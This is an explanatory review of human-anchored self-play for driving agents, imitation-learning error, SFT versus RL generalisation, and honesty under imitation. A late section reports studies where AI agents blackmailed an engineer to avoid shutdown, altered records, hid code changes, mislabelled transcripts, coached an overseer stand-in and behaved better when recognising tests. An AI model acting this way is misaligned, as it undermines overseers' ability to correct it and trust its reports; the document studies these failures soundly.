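L(θ) = L_PPO(θ) + λ · E[D(τ(·|o) ‖ π(·|o))],

where θ stands for the policy's numerical settings. L_PPO is the loss of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard RL algorithm, and pushes the policy towards higher reward. D is the KL divergence from the anchor's action probabilities to the policy's, given an observation o. The average E runs over the observations that π meets while it drives. The constant λ, set to 0.075, determines how much the penalty counts.

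The narrow road example suggests why a light penalty could be enough. Suppose the anchor keeps right 98% of the time. A new policy that picks sides at random earns the same reward either way, so only the penalty pushes it to the right. Once most copies keep right, the reward pushes the same way. The anchor works best early on, while several conventions are still possible. Copies that had already settled on the left would be harder to move. At p = 0.1 and λ = 0.075, the reward pulls left with a slope of 0.80 and the penalty pulls right with a slope of only 0.73.

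The anchor comes first in the divergence, as the distribution of human behavior does in maximum likelihood, so the penalty for adding inhuman behavior is again small. If 1% of the policy's decisions were ones no person would make, and the rest matched the anchor, the divergence would be only about 0.01 nats.

### Why the penalty follows the agent

Cornelisse and colleagues could have compared the two networks on the recorded observations instead, but this would have made the penalty vulnerable to distribution shift. A policy that starts out nearly random is often half off the road or facing the wrong way, and recorded drivers rarely are. The policy could agree with the anchor on every recorded observation and still develop its own driving conventions in other situations.

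Computing the penalty on the states the agent visits closes this gap. This is possible because the anchor is a network that gives action probabilities for any observation, whereas a recording contains only the one action the driver took at each recorded moment.

The drawback is that the anchor is unreliable in unfamiliar positions. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) shows a cloned driver that starts close to the edge of the road, steers back too little, and drifts off. A driver trained by self-play slows down and returns to its lane, having often been in that position during training. A penalty for deviating from the cloned driver would discourage this recovery, so the reward would have to outweigh the penalty.

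In the June study, the reward mostly corrected the anchor's mistakes. Driving on its own among recorded traffic, the 30-minute anchor reached its destination without a collision or leaving the road in 37% of scenes, while the policy trained with that anchor did so in 97%. The researchers don't know exactly how the reward does this, or how bad an anchor can be before the method fails.

### What the human data changed

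The main test used 10,000 scenes not used in training. The policy drove one car while all other road users followed their recorded paths. A collision counted as the policy's fault if the other road user was in front of its car and the car was moving towards them, which excludes cases where a recorded car hit it from behind.

| Training | Human driving used | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road |
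|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation (SMART) | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 17.9% | 16.8% |
| Imitation (SMART) | 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% |
| Self-play, reward only | none | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with anchor | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% |

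With 30 minutes of human driving, the at-fault collision rate was a third of the rate with reward alone. It was also less than half the rate for SMART, a model trained to imitate 52 days of driving, even though SMART had extra training in simulation to keep it close to the recordings. The differences between 30 minutes, 3 hours and 30 hours are within the margins of error of 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points. Ten minutes was probably too little, since the overall collision rate was higher than with no human data.

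The anchored policies also left the road about twice as often, in 1.1% to 1.4% of scenes against 0.6%, which cancels much of the gain. The policy reached its destination without either kind of mishap in 96.7% of scenes with reward alone, 96.8% with 30 minutes of human data, and 97.3% with 3 hours. So the anchor changed the kind of failure more than the number of failures. That may still be an improvement, since the largest speed change in an at-fault collision fell from 14.8 to 7.4 metres per second.

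Cornelisse and colleagues do not separate the possible causes of the off-road result. One possible cause is a weak anchor near road edges. Another is the human paths themselves, since the simulator still counted 0.8% of recorded drives as leaving the road when the researchers replayed them almost exactly.

The clearest change in driving style was speed. Reward-only agents finished in 38 steps on average and anchored agents in 64. PPO discounts later rewards, here by 1% a step, so arriving at step 38 is worth 0.68 and arriving at step 64 only 0.53. The discount therefore rewarded speed, though nobody had asked for it. The anchor offset much of this effect, and the average gap between the agent and the recorded driver along the direction of travel fell from 13.3 metres to 5.6.

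The study also bears on the worry about dilution. Both kinds of agent became about equally good at reaching their destinations, but the reward-only policy diverged further from the anchor as training went on, while the anchored policy stayed close to it. At least in this setting, RL without a penalty steadily moved the agent away from human choices, and a small penalty was enough to prevent this.

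The "thirty minutes of human data" does not, however, include the recordings of real traffic, up to 50,000 of them, that supplied the road layouts, starting positions and destinations for the self-play scenes. With the same anchor but only 10 such scenes, the at-fault rate was 14%. Maps and starting positions are much easier to collect than good demonstrations, but they also contain information about how people use roads.

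### The replayed humans do not react

The June study's main limit is that its "humans" are recordings. If the policy's car edges out in front of a real driver, the driver may brake, honk or swerve, but a recorded car just continues along its path.

Using recorded cars distorts the results in both directions. Some collisions happen only because the recorded car couldn't brake, and some odd driving isn't penalized because it stays clear of the recorded paths. A car that hesitates, creeps forward and stops again might confuse a person into making a mistake, but a recorded car won't react. The test measures whether the policy can adapt to what people did, but not whether people can adapt to the policy, which coordination also requires.

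One of the study's comparisons shows how much the test can mislead. Agents trained directly against recordings, with no self-play, caused collisions in only 0.2% to 0.3% of the replayed scenes, a lower rate than any anchored policy. When placed among copies of themselves, which react to them as recordings cannot, they caused collisions in 0.8% to 1.2% of scenes.

The researchers also looked at the 200 held-out scenes in which the recorded paths crossed most often. In these scenes, policies trained with at least 30 minutes of human data caused collisions in 2.1% to 2.8% of runs, compared with 4.9% for reward alone. Imitation on 52 days of driving caused them in 2.7% of runs, so its disadvantage had nearly disappeared. The benefit of the anchor was also smaller when simple rule-based cars that brake for obstacles replaced the recordings. The collision rate was then 3.8% for reward alone, 2.8%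 with 30 minutes of human data and 3.6% with 3 hours, each with a margin of error of about 0.4 points.

This study gives good evidence that a little human data helps self-play agents avoid collisions with recorded drivers. It is plausible that the data also makes the agents compatible with people, but the study didn't test them with live human drivers.

### Diplomacy, with people who do react

Some of the missing evidence comes from the board game Diplomacy. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and all move at once. Nobody can win without help, so players must cooperate with rivals they will later betray. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they signal their intentions through their moves.

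*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) describes DORA, an agent trained by self-play without human games. DORA was superhuman in a two-player version of the game. In the full game, it learned a style very different from that of agents trained on human play, and its advantage over them depended on who else was playing. One human-like agent among six copies of DORA lost badly, but one DORA among six human-like agents did no better than average.

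Bakhtin and colleagues found that starting self-play from a policy that imitates people isn't enough, because further training still drifts away from conventions that people can work with. They kept a penalty in place throughout. Each player i maximises

u(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ D(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ),

where u is the expected score, π₋ᵢ stands for the other players' policies, and τᵢ is a policy cloned from human games. The idea is the same as in the driving study, but here the policy comes first in the divergence, which makes inhuman actions more expensive. In the earlier case of an agent that does something inhuman in 1% of its decisions, the divergence this way round is about 0.08 nats if the anchor gives that act one chance in a million, or eight times as much.

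The agent, Diplodocus, uses more than one value of λ. When planning a move, it assumes a range of players, including many who stay close to human habits. It chooses its own move with a low λ, which makes it less human-like than the opponents it imagines. The aim is to respond well to people, which sometimes requires acting differently from them.

The team tested two versions of Diplodocus in 200 games against 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people, all anonymous. Among the 48 participants who played more than two games, the two versions had the highest average scores. They ranked first and third by Elo, the rating system used for chess players.

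These opponents could adapt, form alliances or join forces against a player who behaved oddly, so this is much stronger evidence of compatibility than a test against replayed recordings. It shows that anchoring a strong agent to human behaviour can keep it compatible with real people. The result doesn't carry over directly to driving, where a misunderstanding at a junction lasts a second or two and can cause a crash.

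### A larger anchor, or none

*SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger anchor than the June study did. The anchor is a version of SMART trained on the full Waymo dataset. It observes the whole scene, while the policy being trained observes only what is within 50 metres.

Training uses the anchor in two ways. The first, as in Diplomacy, is a KL penalty on the policy's divergence from the anchor. The second is an extra reward at every step, proportional to the log-probability that the anchor gives to the agent's action. The penalty adjusts the agent's choice in its current situation. The reward also counts towards the value of earlier choices, so the agent can learn to avoid situations in which it would later have to do something no person does.

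With both in place, the agent's closest attempt at a recorded path was off by 4.1 metres on average, compared with 12.7 metres for self-play on reward alone. Removing the reward for reaching the destination did not reduce performance. The finished policy has about 65,000 parameters and simulates traffic nearly ten times as fast as the model that anchored it. But in the main experiments, pedestrians and cyclists followed recorded paths during training, so the anchor's contribution is hard to separate from the effect of those paths.

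*SHRED* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026), by contrast, uses no demonstrations or anchor. Cars, pedestrians and cyclists learn together, each with their own physics and reward. The cars' reward comes from GIGAFLOW. Pedestrians lose reward for straying into the road and for walking at unnatural speeds, and cyclists gain reward for riding near the edge of the lane. A car's penalty for a collision doubles if it hits a pedestrian. The researchers also vary the weights, body sizes and physical abilities of individual agents, and hide the destination from some of them.

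SHRED's traffic scored higher for realism than GIGAFLOW's (0.631 against 0.619 on Waymo's measure). Chang and colleagues report that it also beat earlier self-play methods that did use human anchors. When they gave all three kinds of road user the same physics and rewards, SHRED's score dropped to 0.604.

This is evidence that self-play can look human without demonstrations. But people still supplied the conventions, by writing down that pedestrians keep to the pavement and cyclists to the side. Drivers also know many rules that nobody has managed to write down. For example, Sisask and colleagues have not yet found a general way for a program to decide whether a car gave way at a line, and they suggest using human data for such cases. An anchor doesn't need a definition of giving way, but it also copies whatever else the drivers did.

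### Matched choices and matched reasons

In all this work, "human-like decisions" means choices that resemble people's. The KL penalty compares the probabilities that two networks give to the same actions, and the realism scores compare simulated movements with recorded ones. Neither measures why a driver chose to wait. Cornelisse and colleagues report that anchored agents keep longer following distances and yield more at junctions, and they call this more social driving. The term describes how the cars move and is not evidence that the agents have consideration for others.

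The Tartu experiments show that agents can do what a rule requires for reasons other than the rule. In 41% of the 63 encounters, the car on the side road gave way, as the traffic code requires. Sisask and colleagues then hid the stop lines from the agents and ran every encounter again. The outcome changed in only one encounter. The cars that had seemed to obey the line were responding to something else, probably the positions and speeds of the two vehicles.

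Adding a human anchor to that policy wouldn't necessarily fix the problem. The observations Cornelisse and colleagues list for their agents include the road's lanes, lines and edges, and the position, size, heading and speed of nearby road users, but not traffic lights. Many of the recorded drivers must have stopped because a light was red. An agent trained on their choices can learn to stop in the same places by reacting to the cars around it, but at an empty junction it couldn't tell red from green.

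## Behaviour beyond the training examples

The Tartu drivers often gave way in the right places without responding to the stop line, so their good behaviour could disappear when conditions changed. Conditions can change in two ways, and systems that learn by imitation have trouble with both. A system's own mistakes can take it into situations its training examples didn't cover, or someone can change the task, for instance by renaming the controls.

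### How small mistakes add up

Suppose the depot assistant has learned by behavioural cloning to search the aisles as the clerks did. A search takes T steps. In places the clerks went, the assistant chooses a different action from theirs with probability ε, and each wasted step costs 1. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the extra cost can grow with the square of the search's length. The reasoning goes like this:

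1. Until its first mistake, the assistant is somewhere a clerk would have been. Its chance of making that first mistake at any given step is therefore at most ε.
2. After the mistake it may be in an aisle that no clerk's log covers. Its training gives it no guidance there, so in the worst case it wastes all the remaining steps, of which there are at most T.
3. The first mistake could come at any of T steps. Adding up T chances of at most ε, each with a cost of at most T, gives εT².

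With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 10 wasted steps per search. The actual average is lower because a mistake near the end leaves few steps to waste. If every mistake ruins the rest of the search, the assistant goes wrong in about 9.5% of searches and wastes 4.9 steps on average. An assistant that recovered immediately after each mistake would waste only 0.1 steps on average. Doubling the length of the search raises the bound from 10 to 40.

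The same thing can happen in writing. Suppose a program learns to alternate 0 and 1 by looking at the previous digit, and errs once in a thousand digits when that digit is correct. In use it reads its own output, so after one slip its digits stay wrong until a second slip. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a formula for this kind of problem that gives 4.7 wrong digits in 100, instead of the 0.1 expected if the previous digit were always correct. Language models also read their own output, although they can sometimes correct a slip.

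Foster, Block and Misra, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, re-examine whether cloning's error must grow with the square of the task's length. One reason to doubt this is that ε depends on the amount of data. A demonstration of 200 steps contains twice as many decisions as one of 100, so the same number of demonstrations might halve the error rate. With ε = 0.0005 and T = 200, the bound is 20, only double the bound for 100 steps.

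### Correcting the learner where it goes wrong

More recordings of good searches may not help much, because good searches rarely include the places where the assistant gets lost. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a method called DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), which collects human answers in those places:

1. Record the expert doing the task, and train a policy on the recordings.
2. Let the policy do the task, and record the situations it reaches.
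3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the earlier data, retrain on everything, and return to step 2.

Santana describes the expert as answering whether they agree with the learner's action and, if not, what it should have done.

A thought experiment shows why this helps. A clerk controls an entire search, then hands over the first step to the assistant, then the first two, and so on until the assistant controls all T steps. Each handover changes one decision. If ε is now the assistant's error rate in the situations it reaches itself, and u is the most that one wrong decision can add to the total loss when a clerk handles everything afterwards, then each handover adds at most uε to the loss, and all T add at most uTε.

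DAgger helps only where mistakes are recoverable. If a clerk could recover from any wrong turn in one step, u is 1 and the bound is 0.001 × 100 = 0.1. If recovery takes three steps, the bound is 0.3. But if a wrong turn locks the assistant out of the building, u could be as large as 100, which brings the bound back up to 10.

The two values of ε may also differ, because the assistant now has to handle many more kinds of situation and its error rate may be higher than 0.001. The full guarantee adds a constant, applies to the best policy found over many rounds, and assumes a strongly convex (bowl-shaped) training loss, which neural networks generally lack.

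Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space. A person supplied the steering, and each round of training added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. Behavioural cloning did not improve with more laps, because the person's laps were all similar and included no examples of recovering from mistakes. The system trained with DAgger almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds and never did after 15.

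In a Super Mario game, the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching them, so its recordings never showed how to get unstuck. DAgger let the player get stuck during training and recorded what the expert would do there. It helped less in handwriting recognition, where each guess depended only slightly on the one before, raising accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%.

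In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, a much larger study, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) fitted about 40,000 small policies to neural-network experts. Cloning again did worse than DAgger, on both simple control tasks and simulated robots. These experts could answer any number of questions because they were networks, but in the racing game a person had to label about 20,000 moments. The anchored self-play described earlier replaces the person with a cloned network, whose answers are less reliable.

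### A new rule for the same task

Corrections prepare the assistant for its own mistakes, but not for a depot that renumbers its shelves after training. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of change in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They briefly trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model with SFT, then continued with either more SFT or RL, using the same amount of computation for each.

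In one task, a card game, the model saw four playing cards and had to write a formula that used each card once and equalled 24. In training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and every hand included at least one of them. The other task was to follow directions along real streets, using street photographs or descriptions of them. The model was trained with compass directions such as "northeast" and tested with "left", "slightly right" and so on. In both tasks the prompt stated the new rule.

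| Task under the new rule | Before the split | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards shown as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation from text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation from images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The card scores are the share of hands solved, and the navigation scores are the share of single steps chosen correctly. More SFT made the model worse in every case and left it almost unable to navigate. RL helped in every case, but the model still failed about 85% of the card hands. The navigation scores don't reflect the build-up of errors described above. A model that gets 45% of steps right completes a ten-step route about 0.03% of the time, and in the version with images, neither method completed more than 1% of whole routes.

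Chu and colleagues also changed the model's visual input while keeping the rules the same. After training on black cards, the model solved 23.6% of red hands before the split, 13.7% after more SFT and 41.2% after RL. After training in New York, it completed 16.7% of routes around the world before the split, 11.1% after more SFT and 77.8% after RL. There were only 18 such routes, so SFT lowered the number of successes by just one, from 3 to 2, while RL raised it to 14.

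RL's advantage had limits even in these experiments. When the researchers skipped the initial SFT, every RL run failed because the model rambled and the checker could find no answer to score. RL also failed to fix a model that had already received far too much SFT. Some of the benefit came from repeated attempts with feedback. With ten attempts per hand, RL raised the score under the new rule by 6 percentage points, but with one attempt it added only half a point.

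### What the unchanging prompt hid

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the collapse and looked for its cause. Besides the card game, they used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them. The models learned to play using the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right". In one test, the prompt replaced these with the numbers 1 to 4.

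A Qwen model trained only on the correct moves solved 98% of puzzles with the old command words and none when numbers replaced them. The researchers then changed the test so that the prompt specified numbers but the checker accepted only the old words, and the model scored 93%. It could still solve the puzzles, but it ignored the part of the prompt that named the commands. That part had never varied in training, so the model could learn the task without using it.

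To remedy this, Lin and colleagues picked four random words for each training example to stand for the four directions, and explained them in the prompt. They also tried adding worked reasoning to the answers. The training objective was ordinary SFT throughout.

| Training of the Qwen model | Sokoban, old commands | Sokoban, numbers | Sokoban, fake test | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Cards, with 11, 12 and 13 |
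|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 98% | 0% | 93% | 19% | 6% |
| SFT on answers, varied prompts | 91% | 89% | 0% | 9% | 7% |
| SFT on reasoning | 100% | 80% | 3% | 28% | 86% |
| SFT on reasoning, varied prompts | 100% | 98% | 0% | 40% | 89% |
| RL after brief SFT | 90% | 69% | 0% | 10% | 80% |

Varied prompts almost completely solved the problem of renamed commands, but they raised the score on the card rule that Chu and colleagues had used only from 6% to 7%. That rule introduces numbers above 10, which the model had never had to calculate with, so reading the instructions properly was not enough. Worked reasoning raised the score on that rule and also helped with harder puzzles.

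The comparison with RL is less convincing. A Llama model in the same study solved only 43% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles after RL, compared with 99% after SFT on reasoning, which suggests that the RL runs had not gone well. The researchers also took the reasoning for SFT from another Qwen model, which they had first trained with RL on the same tasks, and kept only its correct solutions. SFT therefore matched RL partly by copying solutions that RL had produced.

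### Solutions written by people and by models

None of this tests the imitation of people, but Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (they are a different group from the one behind the MASK benchmark). They trained models on about 20,000 mathematics problems and tested them on mathematics and other subjects. One version of the data used solutions written by people. Others used solutions by a larger Qwen model, with or without the long reasoning that preceded them. Another dataset replaced the problems with Countdown, an arithmetic game similar to the card game, and also included long reasoning.

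| Training data for the 14-billion-parameter model | Mathematics | Programming | Graduate-level science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Human solutions | 74.8% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| Model solutions, no long reasoning | 82.4% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| Model solutions, long reasoning | 95.1% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| Countdown, long reasoning | 91.5% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

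Imitating the human solutions made the model worse at every task in the table, including mathematics, while imitating the model's long reasoning improved them all. Even imitating reasoning about a toy arithmetic game improved programming and science, so the gains probably came from ways of working, such as checking a result or abandoning a failed approach, rather than from knowledge of the subject.

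The comparison was unfair to the human solutions, which were short, uneven in quality and sometimes missing steps, whereas the researchers had discarded every model solution with a wrong answer. It therefore does not show that people are bad examples to imitate. People also tend to write up a solution after finding it and leave out the attempts that failed, so the write-up gives a model little of their thinking to learn from. A fair comparison would need complete, checked human solutions that included the false starts, which Ren and colleagues did not have.

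How well SFT generalised also depended on training time. After one pass through the long reasoning, the model had improved at mathematics but little at other subjects, and it had become worse at some, as earlier studies had reported. After eight passes, most of those scores had risen above their starting point, so a researcher who stopped after one pass would have wrongly concluded that SFT doesn't generalise.

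Model size also mattered. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, learned to write at great length but not to reproduce what made the reasoning work, so it gained little or nothing. This resembles the robot that copied a person's failures because it could not copy the successes.

### Giving imitation as many examples as RL

Comparisons of RL and SFT usually give the SFT model much less to learn from. In RL, the model might generate eight attempts at each problem and learn from all of them, while in SFT it gets one correct solution. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, corrected this imbalance. They trained a Qwen model on mathematics and measured its average score on 12 tests of other kinds of reasoning. The model scored 33.8 before this training and 43.8 after RL. After SFT with one correct solution per problem, it scored between 34.9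 and 40.1, depending on who had written the solutions.

They then gave SFT as many attempts per problem as RL had used, about 138,000 in all. About 99,000 of these ended in a wrong answer. Including them still helped, perhaps because a failed attempt can contain good steps. The best mixture scored 44.4, slightly above RL.

These results suggest that SFT caught up with RL, but the difference of 0.6 points is too small to show that SFT is better. Each score has a standard error of about 0.4, the researchers trained each version only once, and they picked the best of several mixtures after seeing the results. With another base model, the best SFT mixture scored 42.6 and RL scored 42.5.

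In the best mixture, which let SFT catch up, 90% of the attempts came from the model that RL had already trained and 10% came from a larger Qwen model. With the same number of attempts from the larger model alone, SFT reached only 36.7. Hou and colleagues suggest that a model learns more easily from solutions close to its own way of writing. That would fit with DAgger, which also trains a system on situations that it gets into itself.

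They also found that larger collections contain more of the rare solution methods. When they removed solutions that used these methods, the trained model used them less often on new subjects, and the number of correct answers that relied on them fell from 108 to 40 on one test.

Part of the original gap may reflect answer format more than reasoning. On a test with about ten options per question, where guessing would score about 10%, SFT on the larger model's solutions scored 1.1% and RL scored 45.7%. A score this far below chance suggests that the SFT model was not giving its answers in the form the test required. This test and a variant of it account for about 6 of the 9 points between SFT's lowest average and RL's average.

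Chu and colleagues found that SFT on bare answers, one per problem and always with the same instructions, produces a model that fails when the instructions change, and that RL under similar conditions fails less. Lin and colleagues saw the same collapse. But the broader claim in Chu and colleagues' title, that SFT memorizes and RL generalizes, has not held up. With varied prompts, worked reasoning and enough examples, SFT can carry over to new tasks about as well as RL.

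But in the studies by Lin and by Hou, the successful examples came mostly from models trained with RL on the same problems. The solutions were found through RL and then passed on through imitation. A system trained this way imitates RL-trained models rather than people, so the argument that an imitator keeps human limits gives little reassurance about it. The one direct test of human-written solutions went badly, possibly because of the particular solutions used.

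### Teaching the reasons for an answer

Worked reasoning helped models apply arithmetic to new rules, and Anthropic has tried something similar with good conduct. Anthropic's earlier *Agentic Misalignment* described simulations in which language models controlling a fictional company's tools faced a conflict, and some chose to do harm. One option was to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. According to Anthropic's summary, excerpted in skybrian-links' *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in up to 96% of runs.

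Anthropic's usual alignment training consisted mostly of conversations. The company's *Teaching Claude why* explains that this had been enough while people mainly used the models for chat, but that it did not carry over to models acting through tools. When researchers ran a scaled-down version of the training on a smaller model, the rate of bad behaviour fell only slightly and then levelled off.

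*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of additional training. The most direct used scenarios much like the test, with answers in which the model resists the temptation. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that this reduced the blackmail rate from 22% to 15%. When the answers also included the model's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to 3%.

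Another set of examples looked much less like the test. In these, a user faces an ethical dilemma and could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or getting around oversight, and the model gives advice. In the test, the model itself faces the dilemma. According to Clauday, 3 million tokens of this advice reduced bad behaviour as much as 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test. Kutasov and colleagues also found that training directly on test-like scenarios improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and stories about AI systems behaving well, also helped.

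This resembles the Sokoban result, in which the model could score well without reading the names of the commands. A model that learns from scenarios much like the test can likewise score well by recognising the scenario. Advice about many different dilemmas makes this harder, so the model has to rely on something the cases share. The advice data achieved the same effect with about one twenty-eighth of the text, which counts against the objection that answers with reasoning help only because they are longer and provide more training.

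Reasoning learned in one area can also make a model's behaviour worse in another. Ren and colleagues found that SFT on long mathematical reasoning made models much more likely to comply with harmful requests, while SFT on the same solutions without the reasoning had a much smaller effect. The trained models often rationalised complying, for example by concluding that the request was "for educational purposes". Such rationalisations appeared in 67% of responses after training on long reasoning, 31% after training on the solutions alone, and 6% before training. The researchers suspect that the models had learned to keep looking for ways around obstacles, including their own refusals. Adding reasons to the training data therefore doesn't guarantee better conduct, since the effect depends on what the reasoning teaches the model to do when it meets an obstacle.

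Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a blackmail rate of zero in this test. That is a real improvement from 96%, but the test covers only one family of scenarios. In a follow-up, Anthropic researchers explored a wider range of simulated jobs and found agents that altered records, hid a change to a program, mislabelled a transcript or coached a person standing in for a human overseer. A model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

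## Honesty when the target is a human answer

Some of the agents in Anthropic's simulations left false reports. A model can also learn to give unreliable reports from training data in which every answer is honest, if the person who wrote the answers had different information from the model. For example, if a clerk wrote the answers while looking at a shelf the model can't see, the model learns to sound sure without grounds. If the model has better information than the clerk, it may still learn to say what the clerk would have said.

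### When the person knew more

Suppose the clerks look through a window at the shelf before they answer, but the records contain only what was on their screens. The parcel is always in one of four bays. When the screen looks as it does now, the parcel is in bay 1 in 40% of cases, bay 2 in 30%, bay 3 in 20% and bay 4 in 10%. Because the clerks could see the shelf, they always wrote down the right bay and never hedged.

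A model that fits these records as well as possible names bay 1 in 40% of cases, bay 2 in 30%, bay 3 in 20% and bay 4 in 10%. Its choice matches the parcel's position only by chance, so it is right 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 30% of the time. It never writes "I'm not sure", because no clerk did, and assigning any probability to those words would lower its likelihood score.

In the days of GPT-3, one AI safety researcher put this argument in general form. Let x be the answer and h whatever the person saw and the model cannot see. The best imitator's distribution is then

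P(x) = Σ P(x|h) P(h), summed over all possible h.

Drawing an answer from this distribution is equivalent to picking an h at random, according to how common it is, and then answering like someone who had really seen it. In effect, the imitator makes up an observation and reports it as confidently as if it had seen it.

The same thing happens with questions. A clerk who can see the shelf rarely needs to ask the customer what the box looks like, so a model that copies the clerk rarely asks either, even though it can't see the shelf and needs to. A model that knows more than the clerk asks too often, then ignores the reply. Differences in skill also cause errors. Someone who is good at mental arithmetic seldom picks up a calculator, and a model that copies this habit without the skill will get sums wrong. Developers could try to put everything the person knew into the model's input, but people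 rely on far more than they can list, and nothing in the model's output shows when something is missing.

An invented observation can also affect what the model says next. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

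When the model has to choose for itself, it opens each box half the time, which is reasonable. But in the records, everyone who opened box 1 found the prize there. Once the model has opened box 1, Bayes' rule gives

P(prize in 1 | opened 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1.

The model is now certain of a prize when its real chance is ½, because it has counted its own coin toss as an expert's decision. Ortega and colleagues solve this by treating the model's own actions as interventions, which means dropping the factor for how likely an expert was to act that way. The probability then stays at ½ until the box is open. They also show that supervised learning can teach this distinction if it uses a "counterfactual" error signal. The problem disappears when the model can see everything the expert based the choice on.

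The same risk applies to language models because their output becomes part of their input. After the depot model writes "bay 2", it continues the text as though those words came from someone who had looked at the shelf.

### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

In a 2023 talk, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, used similar reasoning to explain why chatbots make things up. As The Decoder reports, Schulman compared what a model learns in pretraining to a store of facts, and fine-tuning to learning how to use that store. If a training question is about the genre of *Star Wars* and the model has already stored the answer, it learns to give answers it has stored. If another question is about the title of the Han Solo spin-off and *Solo* wasn't in the pretraining data, the correct training answer can teach the model to supply a title whether or not it has one stored. The people who write the examples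 usually can't tell which facts the model has stored, and Schulman expected the same problem when a large model writes the examples for a smaller one.

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. To find out which trivia questions were unfamiliar to the model, they sampled 12 answers to each question before fine-tuning and counted how many were wrong. They then fine-tuned three versions of the model that differed only in the answers they were trained to copy.

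| Answers in the fine-tuning data | Response as test questions became less familiar |
|---|---|
| The correct answer to every question | More and more wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, correct answers for the rest | More and more "I don't know" |
| The same number of "I don't know" answers, spread without regard to familiarity | "I don't know" about equally often throughout |

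In a multiple-choice experiment, Kang and colleagues arranged the training data so that the correct answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C, in equal numbers. On unfamiliar test questions, the model's answers drifted towards half B and half C. It had apparently learned the best blind guess for training questions it couldn't answer and used the same guess on new ones.

These results support Schulman's account, at least for short factual questions and a small, old model. They also show that a model can learn to admit ignorance by imitation alone. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect when abstaining was penalized less than a wrong answer. But to teach this by imitation, someone first has to measure what the particular model knows and write "I don't know" as the answer to the questions it can't answer, so the target is no longer what a well-informed person would say.

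The teacher can also be a model. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, studied a method in which a model learns to match a copy of itself that has extra help in its input, such as a worked solution. After one form of this training, the model Qwen3-8B answered 49.1% of science questions correctly but reported an average confidence of 97.2%. It had learned from a copy whose confidence was justified by help that Qwen3-8B no longer had when answering on its own.

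Zhang and colleagues blame the training for this overconfidence, but their figures only partly support them. The model was already far too confident before the training, when it was right 31.0% of the time and 89.7% confident. The training raised its confidence further but raised its accuracy by more, so the gap between the two shrank from 58.7 points to 48.1.

Their remedy provides better evidence for the diagnosis. They had the model attempt each question several times without help, then replaced the confidence it would be trained to copy with the share of attempts that succeeded. Average confidence fell to 38.2% while accuracy stayed at about 50%, so the model became underconfident. With another model and training method, a gap of 22.7 points between confidence and accuracy remained. Still, the results show that a model can copy a teacher's reasoning without also copying the teacher's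 certainty.

*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of such methods, proposes a useful test for when a teacher's extra information does harm. The information is safe to learn from if the learner can reconstruct it from what will be available to it in use. By this test, the learner can safely copy a clerk who works out the bay from details on the screen, but not one who looks through the window.

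### When the model has better information

Now suppose the depot installs cameras in every aisle and scales under every shelf. The assistant receives all this data, while the clerks still have only their screens. The company trains the assistant only on the clerks' answers from ordinary days, when the screens were correct.

Two different rules fit this data perfectly. The assistant could report what the cameras and scales indicate, or it could predict what a clerk would write, which would make it a human-predicting reporter. The rules give different answers when someone takes a parcel without scanning it. An honest assistant answers "no" because the cameras show the theft, while a human-predicting one answers "yes" because the screen still lists the parcel.

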